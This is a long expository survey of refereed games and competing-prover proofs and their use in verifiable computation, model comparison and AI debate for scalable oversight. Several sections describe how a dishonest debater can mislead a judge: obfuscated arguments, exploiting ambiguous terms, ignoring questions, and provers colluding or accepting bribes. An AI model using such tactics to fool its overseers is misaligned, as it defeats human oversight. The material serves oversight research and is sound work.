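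Tossing coins hardly helps the referee under this measure. If a function depends on all n input bits, a referee that tosses coins and errs with probability at most 1/3 must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take two inputs that differ in a single bit and have different answers. If each prover argues as it honestly would for its own input, the transcript is equally valid for both inputs, so the referee can tell them apart only by reading that bit. The result of Condon and colleagues is consistent with this bound because their referee may read the whole input, and only the bits it reads of the debate are counted.

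The lower bound will be hard to improve. If someone proved that a function in NP requires at least log₂ n + 6 bits, the upper bound would imply that its circuits have at least 8n gates. The best known lower bound for such circuits is about 5n.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the referee needs to query only about 20 bits for a million-bit input, whatever the complexity of the problem. That is close to the lower bound for functions that depend on every input bit. However, the upper bound also grows with the size of the circuit that checks the debate, so it varies between problems. For a circuit of 2^40 gates it is 43 bits, which is still very few.

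The result also depends on assumptions that may not hold with a human judge. The provers have unlimited computing power and know the exact circuit that the referee would use. Debaters have no such circuit to write out for a human judge, who may have to read much of an argument to understand one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, when the judge is an opaque system such as a large language model, and when the answer depends on human values. They also leave open whether debates between real language models would need only logarithmically many queries.

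## Finding the truth when at least one prover is honest

A referee can settle a debate about a billion-gate circuit by reading 33 bits only if one prover knows the value of every gate and points out any false one. Every refereed game needs such a prover. Games with k provers assume that at least one follows the protocol, while the others may do anything and the referee does not know which is honest. Kol and Raz require this for each input separately, so the honest prover can differ from input to input.

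Requiring at least one honest prover is a much weaker condition than requiring an honest majority. If ten servers report the result of a computation and the referee takes a vote, six liars who give the same false result win. A referee who can settle a dispute between any two servers finds the right result even if nine of the ten are lying.

Feige and colleagues first posed the problem in terms of unreliable communication. Their referee consults a truthful adviser with unlimited computing power, called an oracle, but an adversary may tamper with the lines between them. A fairness condition guarantees, in essence, that some of the oracle's messages arrive uncorrupted. To the referee, a line the adversary controls is like a lying prover, and a clean line is like an honest one. As in the open game, a polynomial-time referee can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, with or without private coins.

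### A dispute over a billion steps

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum put this assumption to practical use in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client with a weak computer sends the same program to several servers and wants to get the correct output even if only one of them is honest. An honest server doesn't need unlimited computing power, since it only has to run the program and answer questions about the run.

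Suppose the program takes 2^30 steps, about a billion, and two servers report different outputs. The machine's state after each step is the contents of its memory and registers. Both servers start from the same state, because the client knows the program and its input, but they end in different ones. So at some step they must go from the same state to different states, and at least one of them has carried out that step incorrectly.

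A state may fill gigabytes, so the servers send only its hash. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns data of any length into 256 bits. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues explain in *Verde* (2025) that the referee can then find the disputed step by binary search, as in the game for EXP, but here it compares the two servers' hashes of the state at each midpoint. After 30 halvings, one step is left. The servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The referee carries out this step itself and rejects any server whose result is wrong.

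The hashes for the search take up 1,920 bytes. A dishonest server gains nothing by copying the honest server's hash at some midpoint, since that only moves the dispute to a later part of the run.

The referee can check the last step without the whole memory, because a single instruction reads and writes only a few cells. The servers therefore hash the memory as a Merkle tree, hashing each cell, then each pair of neighbouring hashes, and so on until a single hash remains. To prove what one of 2^30 cells contains, a server sends the contents and the 30 neighbouring hashes on the path to the top, which total 960 bytes. The referee recomputes the top hash from these and compares it with the one that both servers accepted. After executing the instruction, it uses the same neighbouring hashes to compute the correct new top hash.

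The method assumes that nobody can find a collision, meaning two different pieces of data with the same hash. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible pieces of data than hashes, but for a good hash function no known method finds one in a feasible time. A server that found a suitable collision could agree with its opponent on the hash of a state and then claim false contents for a memory cell under that hash. The guarantee therefore covers only servers with limited computing power.

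The search needs this assumption unless PSPACE equals EXP. The referee tosses no secret coins, so both servers may hear everything, and a computation of 2^n steps needs only n halvings. If the method also worked against provers of unlimited power, an open game could decide every problem in EXP, but open games can decide only problems in PSPACE. The game for EXP doesn't need the assumption because its test points are secret.

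*Refereed delegation of computation* also contains a one-round protocol without hashes for shallow circuits with a regular layout. At the time, all known one-round protocols with a single server relied on cryptographic assumptions. The paper describes Quin, a prototype of the search with hashes that works on ordinary Windows programs, and reports that it was practical in tests on commercial cloud servers.

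With N servers, the referee runs disputes between pairs of servers and eliminates every server whose claim fails. An honest server never loses a dispute, and each dispute eliminates at least one server, so after at most N − 1 disputes all the remaining servers agree. At 30 halvings per dispute, ten servers need at most nine disputes, or 270 halvings, and a knockout tournament completes them in four stages of 30 halvings each. The referee has to eliminate the server rather than its answer, because a dishonest server could report the correct output and then lose on purpose.

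### Trading rounds for longer messages

The referee in Kol and Raz's protocol can ask about many layers of a circuit at once, which saves rounds but makes the messages longer. With r rounds, checking a circuit of s gates in d layers takes d^(1/r) bits of communication times a factor polynomial in log s. For 2^20 layers, d^(1/r) is about a million with one round and 32 with four. An honest prover has to evaluate the whole circuit in either case.

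During the questioning, the only thing a customer who uses this protocol needs to know about the input is the value of its low-degree extension at one random point. Computing this value takes slightly more time than reading the input once, so the customer can do it before handing over the data and then delete their own copy.

Two people who each hold half of the input can also share the referee's job. Aaronson and Wigderson introduced this setting, in which two competing provers who know both halves try to convince the two people of opposite answers. The low-degree extension is linear in the input, so each person computes the contribution of their half at the random point, and one sends the other a single number. Kol and Raz's protocol shows that a function with small, shallow circuits needs little communication in this setting. Proving that some function needs a lot of communication in every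 one-round protocol of this kind would therefore prove that it has no such circuits, a kind of result that is rare and difficult to prove.

### Choosing the better of two models

In refereed delegation, the referee knows which program the servers should run. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) applies the assumption that at least one prover is honest to a case without such a program. The referee, called the learner, has two models and wants to know which is more accurate. It can get predictions from each model but cannot look inside. The paper's example is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction may require a researcher to produce the proteins, purify them and image them with an electron microscope.

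If two models answer yes or no, and a model's loss is the share of inputs it gets wrong, then only the inputs on which they disagree matter for comparing them. If there are 2^100 possible inputs and the models disagree on 1,000 of them, the learner has almost no chance of finding a disagreement by trying random inputs. It needs the provers to find the disagreements, and it has to make sure that they don't show it a biased selection.

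The learner first uses the provers to count the inputs on which the two models disagree. One prover claims a total, along with a count for the inputs that begin with 0 and a count for those that begin with 1. If the total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong, and the other prover names it. The learner splits that half again, and after 100 rounds the claim concerns a single input, which the learner checks by querying both models. It then repeats the procedure with the provers' roles reversed and keeps a total that passes these checks.

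Suppose there are 1,000 disagreements. To draw one at random, the learner picks a random number from 1 to 1,000, say 638, and asks for the 638th disagreement in dictionary order. The provers name an input, and the learner uses the counting procedure to check that exactly 637 disagreements come before it, so a dishonest prover cannot influence the choice.

At each disagreement, exactly one of the two models is wrong. If one model's loss is more than 1.1 times the other's, it is wrong on more than 52% of the disagreements. By the standard bound for averages, a random sample of about 4,100 disagreements is enough to identify the worse model with 99% confidence, however rare disagreements are. To guarantee a loss within a factor 1 + ε of the better model's, the protocol exchanges a number of bits equal to (1 + 1/ε²) times a polynomial in the input length.

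The learner still needs the truth at these 4,100 inputs. If the provers can also look up the truth, it asks them for the values. The first time they give different answers, it looks up that one value itself and from then on believes the prover who was right. The learner then makes only one query, but the honest prover still has to carry out the experiments. If the provers have no access to the truth, the learner must make all the queries itself.

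According to Canetti and colleagues, a learner with a single prover would have to look up the truth at almost every input to do comparably well. Suppose, for example, that two models disagree on three of 2^100 inputs, and that the first model is right on one of the three and the second on the other two. A dishonest prover who favours the first model shows the learner only the one where that model is right. An opposing prover would point to the other two, but without one the learner has to search for them among all the inputs.

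A single prover can help if the learner accepts a fixed margin of error. To reach a margin of 0.1 percentage points in an earlier protocol, the learner must send the prover a million inputs and keep another 1,000 inputs with known answers hidden from it, up to constant factors. Both numbers grow without limit as the margin shrinks.

Models that predict numbers are harder to compare, because a huge error on one rare input can decide which is worse. Canetti and colleagues therefore have the learner sample inputs more often where the two predictions are far apart. If the predictions differ by 10, at least one is off by 5 or more, so the sample will include large errors that distinguish the models. The guarantee is weaker, with the chosen model's loss at most 3 + ε times that of the better one.

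### Disputes on blockchains and over neural networks

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain, and computing on it is expensive because they all repeat the work. Systems called optimistic rollups run programs elsewhere and post only the results, which stand unless somebody objects. *Game of Coding* (2026) explains that after an objection, the blockchain guides the two sides by bisection to the first step where they differ and recomputes only that step. *TAO* (2025) lists Truebit, Arbitrum and OP Stack as systems that use this method. Arun and colleagues trace these systems back to refereed delegation, and Canetti and colleagues report that a protocol from that work is in commercial use among agents with money at stake.

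A blockchain can act as referee even though everyone can read the referee's program and messages, because the search needs no secret randomness. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* uses a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, as the referee and proves its protocols secure for two and for n servers.

Arun and colleagues, mostly at the company Gensyn, adapted the method to training and using neural networks. Ordinary cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly need no second server, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a network with 125 million parameters, proving one training step takes about 15 minutes.

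In *Verde*, the state is the network's parameters and the optimiser's records, and each step is one training step. Hashing the state takes about 15 seconds for a model with eight billion parameters, so hashing it after every step would take too long. The servers therefore hash only 20 checkpoints at first. If training took 8,000 steps, comparing these checkpoints narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The servers rerun those with 20 new checkpoints, then rerun the disputed 20 steps and hash every state. They repeat less than 6% of the training but must store a few hundred gigabytes of checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints at each stage, they repeat about 1% and store a few terabytes.

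The referee then narrows the dispute to one operator within the training step, such as a matrix multiplication. If the servers disagree about the structure of the network, the referee compares their claims with the client's specification. If they disagree about an operator's input, a Merkle proof or an earlier operator's output shows who is right. The referee has to compute the operator's output itself only if the servers agree on the input but claim different outputs, and this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

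These protocols require two honest servers to get exactly the same result, which computers often don't. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Adding −100,000,000, 100,000,000 and 1 therefore gives 1 if the computer starts with the first two numbers, and 0 if it starts with the last two. Graphics processors split sums among thousands of threads in different ways, so an honest server could lose a dispute because of its hardware. Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of the additions. On one processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, it made training a model with a billion parameters 67% slower, so two servers together use about 3.3 times as much computing time as a single ordinary run. On a smaller processor, the slowdown was 374%.

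These measurements cover single processors and 32-bit arithmetic, but large models train on many processors, often with less precise numbers. The paper also doesn't report disputes between rival companies.

*TAO* allows small differences between the servers' results instead of eliminating them. It sets a tolerance for each type of operator and finds the first operator at which the servers differ by more than that. It then settles the dispute by comparing the result with a proven bound on rounding errors or, if the bound is too loose to be useful, by letting a committee vote. The vote weakens the guarantee, because one honest member cannot outvote the others. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) contrasts eliminating differences with tolerating them. It notes that other systems avoid the problem by replacing a model's numbers with fixed-point or whole numbers, which changes the model.

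### When no prover is honest

If all the servers report the same false result, there is no dispute, and the referee accepts it. If their results are all false but differ, the referee rejects all but one and accepts the last. Arun and colleagues point out this limitation for *Verde*, and it applies to every protocol in which the referee detects errors only when servers disagree.

Adding servers helps only if they fail independently. If each of three servers is independently dishonest with probability 1/10, the chance that all three are dishonest is 1/1,000. But if all three run in one data centre, and an attacker controls it with probability 1/100, the referee is at least ten times as likely to be fooled. Adding a hundred more servers in the same data centre would not bring that risk below 1/100. Arun and colleagues therefore call for a large pool of providers that are unlikely to collude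 or to share faults.

The learner can also err by trusting one prover because the other has lied. In *Refereed Learning*, the learner believes whichever prover was right where their answers first differed. If both are dishonest, one of them can tell the truth at that point and lie freely afterwards. Canetti and colleagues propose that the learner finish by asking the discredited prover which of the other's answers were false and checking one of them, which takes one more query. This works if the provers are real opponents, but not if they are working together.

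A prover can also be honest but unable to find the error. In refereed delegation, the honest server only has to rerun the program, but comparing black-box models can be far harder. Suppose two models each answer yes on a single input, and one of the models is correct. A prover who knows nothing else about the models has to find one of these two inputs among 2^100. Canetti and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even if the provers can read the models' code, because an efficient general protocol would solve satisfiability, which most researchers believe takes exponential time. The provers can work efficiently in special cases, for example if each model depends on only a few known bits of the input.

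The assumption that at least one prover is honest is therefore also an assumption about ability. This matters in AI debate too, where some experiments instruct human judges to assume that one debater is honest. A frozen copy of a debater plays a role there similar to the hash, because it can show what the debater meant earlier.

### Paying provers to tell the truth

In a refereed game, one prover wins even if both lie, so the referee has to assume that one of them is honest. Chen, McCauley and Singh replace this assumption with payments in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*. In their example, Arthur hires Merlin to solve a problem and Megan to check the answer. Merlin and Megan each want to earn as much as possible, and they are neither partners nor opponents. Arthur has to choose payments that make it worthwhile for Merlin to give the right answer and for Megan to contradict a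 wrong one.

Suppose the problem is the program with a billion steps, and Arthur can settle any dispute by bisection. If Megan confirms Merlin's result, Merlin gets $50 and Megan gets $10. If she objects and is right, Merlin pays a fine of $50 and she gets $40. If she objects and is wrong, she pays $10 and Merlin still gets his $50. Megan therefore earns $30 more by objecting to a wrong result than by confirming it, and $20 more by confirming a right result than by objecting. Merlin can predict this, so his best choice is to give the right result. Game theorists call this reasoning from the last move to the first backward induction. Chen and colleagues require a strong form of it, in which each prover's strategy must be a best reply at every point the game could reach, whatever that prover believes about how the game got there.

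How much the provers can prove depends on how much a wrong answer costs them. Chen and colleagues scale all payments to lie between −1 and 1. Roughly speaking, a protocol has a utility gap of u if a prover who causes a wrong answer loses at least 1/u, so the protocol still works if the provers don't care about smaller losses. For polynomially many provers and rounds, the classes are:

- With a constant gap, the verifier can decide what a polynomial-time machine can decide by asking a constant number of NEXP questions.
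- With a polynomial gap, the machine may ask as many NEXP questions as it has time for, and the class is P^NEXP.
- With an exponential gap, the machine may run for exponential time, but each question must have polynomial length. The provers then have to care about differences far smaller than a cent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these provers are more powerful than the competing provers in a refereed game, which can decide only problems in EXP. This conclusion holds only if P^NEXP is larger than EXP, which nobody has proved.

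Payments can make a "no" answer trustworthy. Two isolated provers can prove a yes-answer to any NEXP question, but there is no known way for them to prove a no-answer. Arthur lets them either answer "no" and receive nothing, or answer "yes" and go through the proof, which earns them $1 if he accepts it and costs them $1 if he doesn't. If the true answer is yes, an honest proof succeeds with probability at least 2/3, so they expect to earn at least 33 cents. If it is no, any proof succeeds with probability at most 1/3, so they expect to lose at least 33 cents. The provers therefore maximize their expected payment by answering truthfully.

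The rule can fail if Arthur's later questions depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues explain that cooperating provers may answer one question wrongly to gain on others. For example, a team that shares all the payments might falsely answer "no" to the first question, losing about 33 cents, to get ten further questions whose answers are all yes and earn about $3.33 from them. If the provers don't cooperate, the verifier can treat the questions as a separate game, in which nobody gains from what happens elsewhere.

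Canetti and colleagues expect that, in their comparison of models, payments could also replace the assumption that one prover is honest. With large rewards for the winner and harsh penalties for provable contradictions, each prover would do best by offering its most accurate model and never telling a lie that its opponent could expose. However, a prover has no incentive to make improvements that the learner cannot detect. If the learner cannot detect differences in loss below 0.1 percentage points, for example, a prover whose loss has fallen to that level already wins at least half of the time.

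Payments require further assumptions. Merlin gains $100 if Megan stays silent about a wrong result, and she loses $30, so any bribe between these amounts leaves both better off. The theory rules out such bribes by not letting the provers communicate once the protocol has begun. It also assumes they have unlimited computing power, so checking is free. If rerunning the program costs Megan $5, she is better off confirming Merlin's result without checking it unless she expects it to be wrong at least one time in six. Arun and colleagues list paying servers for this work among their unsolved problems.

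## Competing-prover mechanisms in AI debate protocols

AI debate uses training rather than payments to discourage lying. The judge names a winner, the winning model receives a reward and the losing model a penalty, and over many debates both learn to argue in whatever way wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for questions that people can't judge without help.

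### Speeches that everyone hears

In the debate game, two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the whole debate and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument, so the judge doesn't have to compare every advantage of both places. Alice would lose if she switched to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a sufficient rebuttal to Alaska.

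AI debate is the open game that the theory of refereed games starts from. If a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge and the debaters have unlimited computing power, debates with n statements correspond to level n of the polynomial hierarchy, and debates with polynomially many statements correspond to PSPACE. Irving and colleagues take this result from a textbook theorem about formulas with quantifiers, and the first version of their paper mentions neither refereed games nor multi-prover proofs. Unlike the provers in a refereed game, their debaters choose which answer to defend and may both defend the same one.

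### Who speaks first

When debaters take turns, one of them has the last word. The paper's only experiment suggests how much this can matter. Two debaters see an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a neural network, sees only the pixels they reveal, one per turn. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. A search program plays both sides and tries 10,000 continuations before each move. The judge recognises 48.2% of the digits from four randomly chosen pixels and 59.4% from six. The table shows how often the honest debater wins.

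| Pixels revealed | The liar's false digit | Honest debater moves first | Honest debater moves second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | open until the end | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 | fixed in advance | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 | open until the end | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | fixed in advance | 87.4% | 90.4% |

Moving second helps the honest debater by 14 to 17 percentage points if the liar doesn't have to name its false digit in advance, but by only about three points if it does. The judge considers only which pixels the debaters have revealed, so a debater who could win by moving first can also win by moving second with the same strategy, always ignoring the opponent's latest move. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't misreport them, so the experiment is weak evidence about debates in words.

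Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies for an unfair speaking order. The judge could compare two debates held in opposite orders, or give one side extra points, as in the board game Go. Both debaters could also speak at the same time, which makes the game symmetric, but Irving and colleagues warn that this may make it noisier or harder to learn. A debater may then have to randomise, as in the game with sealed one-bit messages. With only one simultaneous exchange, the debate becomes the sealed game of the class S₂P.

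A longer debate of this kind, in which everyone reads both speeches before the next round, decides only problems in PSPACE if the yes-debater's chance of winning is clearly higher on yes-inputs than on no-inputs. Suppose the yes-debater claims that it can win with probability 0.9 and supports this with a short list of opening speeches to choose from at random, as in Lipton and Young's sampling argument. The no-debater replies with one speech, and the yes-debater states its chance of winning after each speech on its list. These chances must average about 0.9. If the original claim was clearly too high, at least one of these chances is also too high, and the no-debater picks it for the next round. The speeches now alternate, so a machine with polynomial memory can evaluate the debate.

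### Hidden thoughts and extra debaters

Real debaters also hide their reasoning, which the theory ignores. Chess players see the whole board but not each other's thoughts, and Irving and colleagues point out that this makes chess somewhat like a game with hidden information for players with limited computing power. They regard this as a drawback and propose showing each debater the other's activations, the numbers that its neural network computed in earlier turns. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute, but they do not test it. The secrecy that raises refereed games from PSPACE to EXP is different, because there the referee hides its questions from the provers.

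The paper also considers using a new pair of debaters for every step, so that a later debater has no reason to defend an earlier one's false statement. These debaters are not isolated, because they still read everything said before them, so a judge cannot use them for the consistency checks that let proof systems with isolated provers decide every problem in NEXP. The judge would also have to rate individual statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than choosing the overall winner. Cross-examination, a later protocol by Barnes and Christiano covered in the next section, uses isolated copies of a debater.

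### Honest debaters with limited computing power

In the open game, an honest debater may have to simulate exponentially many steps of a computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest prover to polynomial time, allows the dishonest prover unlimited time, and has the verifier spend far less time than the computation takes. The computation may consult human judgement, which the paper models as a black box that answers yes or no. A prover's query to the box represents the model's prediction of what a person would say, while a verifier's query requires a real person to answer. The aim is to need only a constant number of real answers, however long the computation is.

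All parties can read all messages, so this is again an open game. In each round, each prover sends a message without seeing the other's message for that round. Either may send an empty message, so the definition also covers debates in which the provers take turns.

For a computation with T steps and S bits of memory, the paper proves that the honest prover needs time proportional to T log T and the verifier needs time proportional to S log T. With about a million steps and 1,000 bits of memory, the provers could bisect the run as in refereed delegation. After 20 halvings, the verifier has read about 20,000 bits and the provers disagree about a single step, so a person has to judge only that step. The provers don't need hashes because the memory is small enough to send in full, so the method works even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

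An opposing prover matters more in AI debate than in ordinary proofs. One prover can prove every claim in PSPACE, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this theorem fails if computations may consult an arbitrary black box. Suppose a contract has a million clauses and is acceptable only if a person would accept every one. If exactly one clause is bad, a single dishonest prover can treat it as acceptable, and a verifier who picks 100 clauses at random for human judgement has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. An opposing prover can name the bad clause, so one human judgement settles the dispute. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless studies efficient single-prover protocols for computations that consult a black box. These protocols have to exclude cases like this contract.

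If human judgements are predictable, nobody has to randomise, and the honest prover always wins. Real judges vary, which creates a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open. A dishonest prover who simulates a random process can choose results that make every step look plausible but the overall outcome extremely unlikely, such as 20 coin tosses that all land heads. The 2023 paper extends its results to random judgements and formalises the main theorem of this part in Lean.

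One way to stop such a liar is to have both provers name a random number simultaneously and let the sum decide the random step, just as both can supply the referee's coins in the sealed game. A liar can then only misstate the probability of a step, which the verifier can check by asking several people the same question. A hundred answers are enough to distinguish a probability of 50% from 70% with at most a 3% chance of error.

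### When neither debater can find the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate requires the debaters to write out the full argument in a form that people could check. Recursive debate avoids this work. One debater splits a claim into subclaims, the other attacks one of them, and the debate continues on that subclaim. But a dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims that are very hard to check. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The opponent must choose one to attack and picks a true one 99% of the time. Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020 after it came up in experiments.

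Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address the problem by giving the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only assigns a probability to each. After seeing these probabilities, Alice picks the subclaim to debate next and must claim that Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. In earlier protocols, the opponent chose which subclaim to attack.

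In the example, Bob can give each of the 100 subclaims a probability of 99%. Under a simplified scoring rule, when Alice calls a probability too low, she gains 0.01 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. A subclaim picked without further knowledge is true 99% of the time, so her average gain is zero. If she calls the probability too high, the signs reverse and her average gain is still zero. She could gain on average only by knowing something about the subclaims that Bob's probabilities leave out. If neither player can find a flaw in the probabilities, Bob wins.

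The protocol limits Bob's computing power relative to Alice's. He needs probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the true ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that he can find them with not much more computation than she uses. They construct his strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. This requires her strategy to be fixed, so in their analysis Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. In a refereed game between unlimited provers who randomise, the order of commitment makes no difference. In this protocol, the formal strategies are fixed functions of what a player has seen, and chance enters through the random choice of the question. Bob is guaranteed to win on average against a dishonest prover.

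Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. If the conclusion needs all 100 subclaims and Alice knows that each is true, Bob can call each one 99% likely. Alice can correct any one of these probabilities by only one percentage point, but together they leave the conclusion in doubt, because the chance that at least one subclaim is false could be anything from 1% to 100%, depending on how the errors are correlated.

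The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if her argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. An argument that needs any 60 of the 100 subclaims to be true is more robust. If each subclaim is false with probability 1%, one is false on average, and the chance that more than 40 are false is at most 1/41 (about 2.4%), however the subclaims are correlated. An unstable argument may lose even if it is correct, but instability doesn't help a dishonest prover win.

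A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem. The earlier version defined stability through conditional probabilities, while the corrected one uses the probability of each subclaim taken on its own. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists further limits. The proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm, and the prover has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue. The agenda cites the 2025 paper, so the correction may have changed some of these details.

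### A judge who may ask questions

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares protocols in which the judge, called the verifier, learns together with the provers. In some of them the verifier can ask questions. The table lists five of the paper's seven protocols and the complexity class that each reaches in theory. MA is the version of NP in which the verifier may toss coins.

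| Protocol | Who sends messages | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | one prover, once; the verifier cannot ask anything | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | a helpful or a hostile prover, chosen at random, once | MA |
| Single-prover questioning | the verifier and one prover, in turns | PSPACE |
| Debate | the verifier and two opposing provers, in turns | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover questioning | the verifier and two isolated provers with the same goal | NEXP |

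The paper proves that the valid proof systems in which the verifier questions one prover are exactly the approximate equilibria of a game where the verifier commits first and all players optimize for the worst possible input. These equilibria are hard to find, and the experiments use simpler training methods, so the complexity classes don't predict which protocol will be most accurate.

In one task, small neural networks decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes have the same structure. The verifier's network has fewer layers than the prover's and cannot solve every case alone. When it could question a single prover, it learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly. It did not improve with single messages, debate or two isolated provers. The verifier that questioned a single prover could pick a random node in one graph and ask for a matching node in the other. A verifier that cannot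 ask questions cannot do this, and Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the method is harder to learn with two provers.

The other task used two language models from 2024, GPT-4o as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The data were 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct Python solution and another in which a model had inserted a subtle bug. Half of these changes took at most seven single-character edits. Over eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned the models on conversations in which they had received a reward. Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone. Questioning one prover or two isolated provers helped most, improving accuracy by around 11%. This favours a judge who can ask questions over one who receives a single message, although the questioned provers could also write more.

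Debate did worse because the verifier rejected too many correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day think this is partly because a debater arguing against a program needs to show only one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. Training made the imbalance worse, because it reused only conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly, and the verifier rarely accepted. The researchers then replaced the verifier's guess with the true answer in a share of the training conversations that fell from 80% to zero. This reduced the number of programs that the verifier misjudged in every one of its ten attempts, especially in debate. It also made a verifier without a prover much more accurate.

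Average accuracy was about the same with one prover as with two, although isolated provers are more powerful in theory. Two provers did better on the worst cases, leaving the smallest share of programs that the verifier always misjudged under the original training. In a sample conversation from before training, the verifier begins by asking the two provers different questions about the program, whereas in the proofs for NEXP the referee gains from asking both the same question and comparing their answers.

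The paper reports comparisons from 2024 between debate and single-prover protocols, but it doesn't test simultaneous against alternating speeches. Kenton and colleagues found that judges reached better verdicts with debate than with a single prover, but only slightly better than when judging alone. Arnesen and colleagues found that training the provers made the judge more accurate in debate but not in the single-prover protocol.

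### Secret questions

None of the seven protocols sends private questions to two opposing provers, as the refereed games that reach EXP do. The 2018, 2023 and 2025 protocols are open debates, and Hammond and Adam-Day isolate provers only when they share a goal. None of the seven makes only one side forget, the rule that raises refereed games to NEXP or coNEXP. This work has therefore not tested either mechanism, even with small models.

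The human judge is one obstacle to the EXP construction, which works only if every step of the computation can be written as a formula. A person's opinion on whether a contract clause is acceptable has no such formula. Bisection doesn't need a formula because the judge only has to decide one ordinary step, so it works with a black box.

This obstacle disappears for tasks with exact rules. Two models could use Kol and Raz's protocol to dispute the result of a long program run, with a referee program choosing the secret points and checking the replies. Hammond and Adam-Day's framework already allows private message channels between the verifier and each prover. Such an experiment would show whether models can play a game with secret questions, but not whether people could judge one.

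Prover-estimator debate dropped the counterarguments used in the 2018 game. The UK AI Security Institute would like to restore them, and possibly cross-examination, without letting obfuscated arguments return. In its agenda, the institute asks, "Can results or techniques from multi-prover interactive proofs be applied to this setting?"

A consistency check between isolated provers needs no formula for human judgement, so it could work with a human judge. But it exposes a liar only if the liar's isolated copies give different answers. In the example with 100 subclaims, two isolated copies of Alice could both answer that every subclaim is true, because neither knows which one is false. The judge would then learn nothing about where the flaw is. A useful answer to the Institute's question would therefore have to combine isolation with something like Bob's probabilities, which don't require anyone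 to find the flaw.

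## Cross-examining frozen copies and the claim that debate reaches NEXP

One AI debate protocol isolates a debater from its opponent's later moves by letting each side question a saved copy of the other, taken from an earlier point in the debate. Its designers claim that this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed the protocol at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, while running debates between people, and published it in 2020.

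### A term with two meanings

In these experiments, two people who knew the answer to a physics puzzle argued before a judge who didn't. For example, when an ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts in a glass of water, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Debates with free-form speeches were unreliable even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject.

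The researchers then had each debater split an argument into a few short claims, and the debate continued on one disputed claim at a time. The judge only had to decide the last and narrowest dispute. But an argument had to fit into 250 characters, which left little room for definitions, and the dishonest debater exploited that.

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes both ends, the smaller claims are true, but they count 5 twice. If "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, nothing is counted twice, but the second claim is false because 7 is the only prime in that range. The dishonest debater can choose whichever meaning defends the part that the honest debater attacks.

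In a case this small, the honest debater can explain the trick to the judge. The physics debates were harder. One dishonest debater argued that an iceberg's displacement increases when air escapes from it, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't cause a spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The judge can't just penalise vague wording, because the 250-character limit forces honest debaters to be vague too.

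### The rules of cross-examination

Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater as it was at that moment. If the debater is an AI system, this frozen copy has fixed weights and a fixed context. The opponent can later send the copy a question of up to 200 characters and quote the reply to the judge. The copy doesn't know which claim the debate has moved on to.

In the primes debate, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent to define "between 5 and 10" using <, > and =. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater attacks the claim that this range contains two primes. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the step from the two smaller claims to the total. A debater whose copies give different definitions also loses, because the opponent can quote the contradiction. The judge reads only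 the quoted replies, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time. Under the 2019 rules, a debater could ask the same question about ten times and choose which reply to show.

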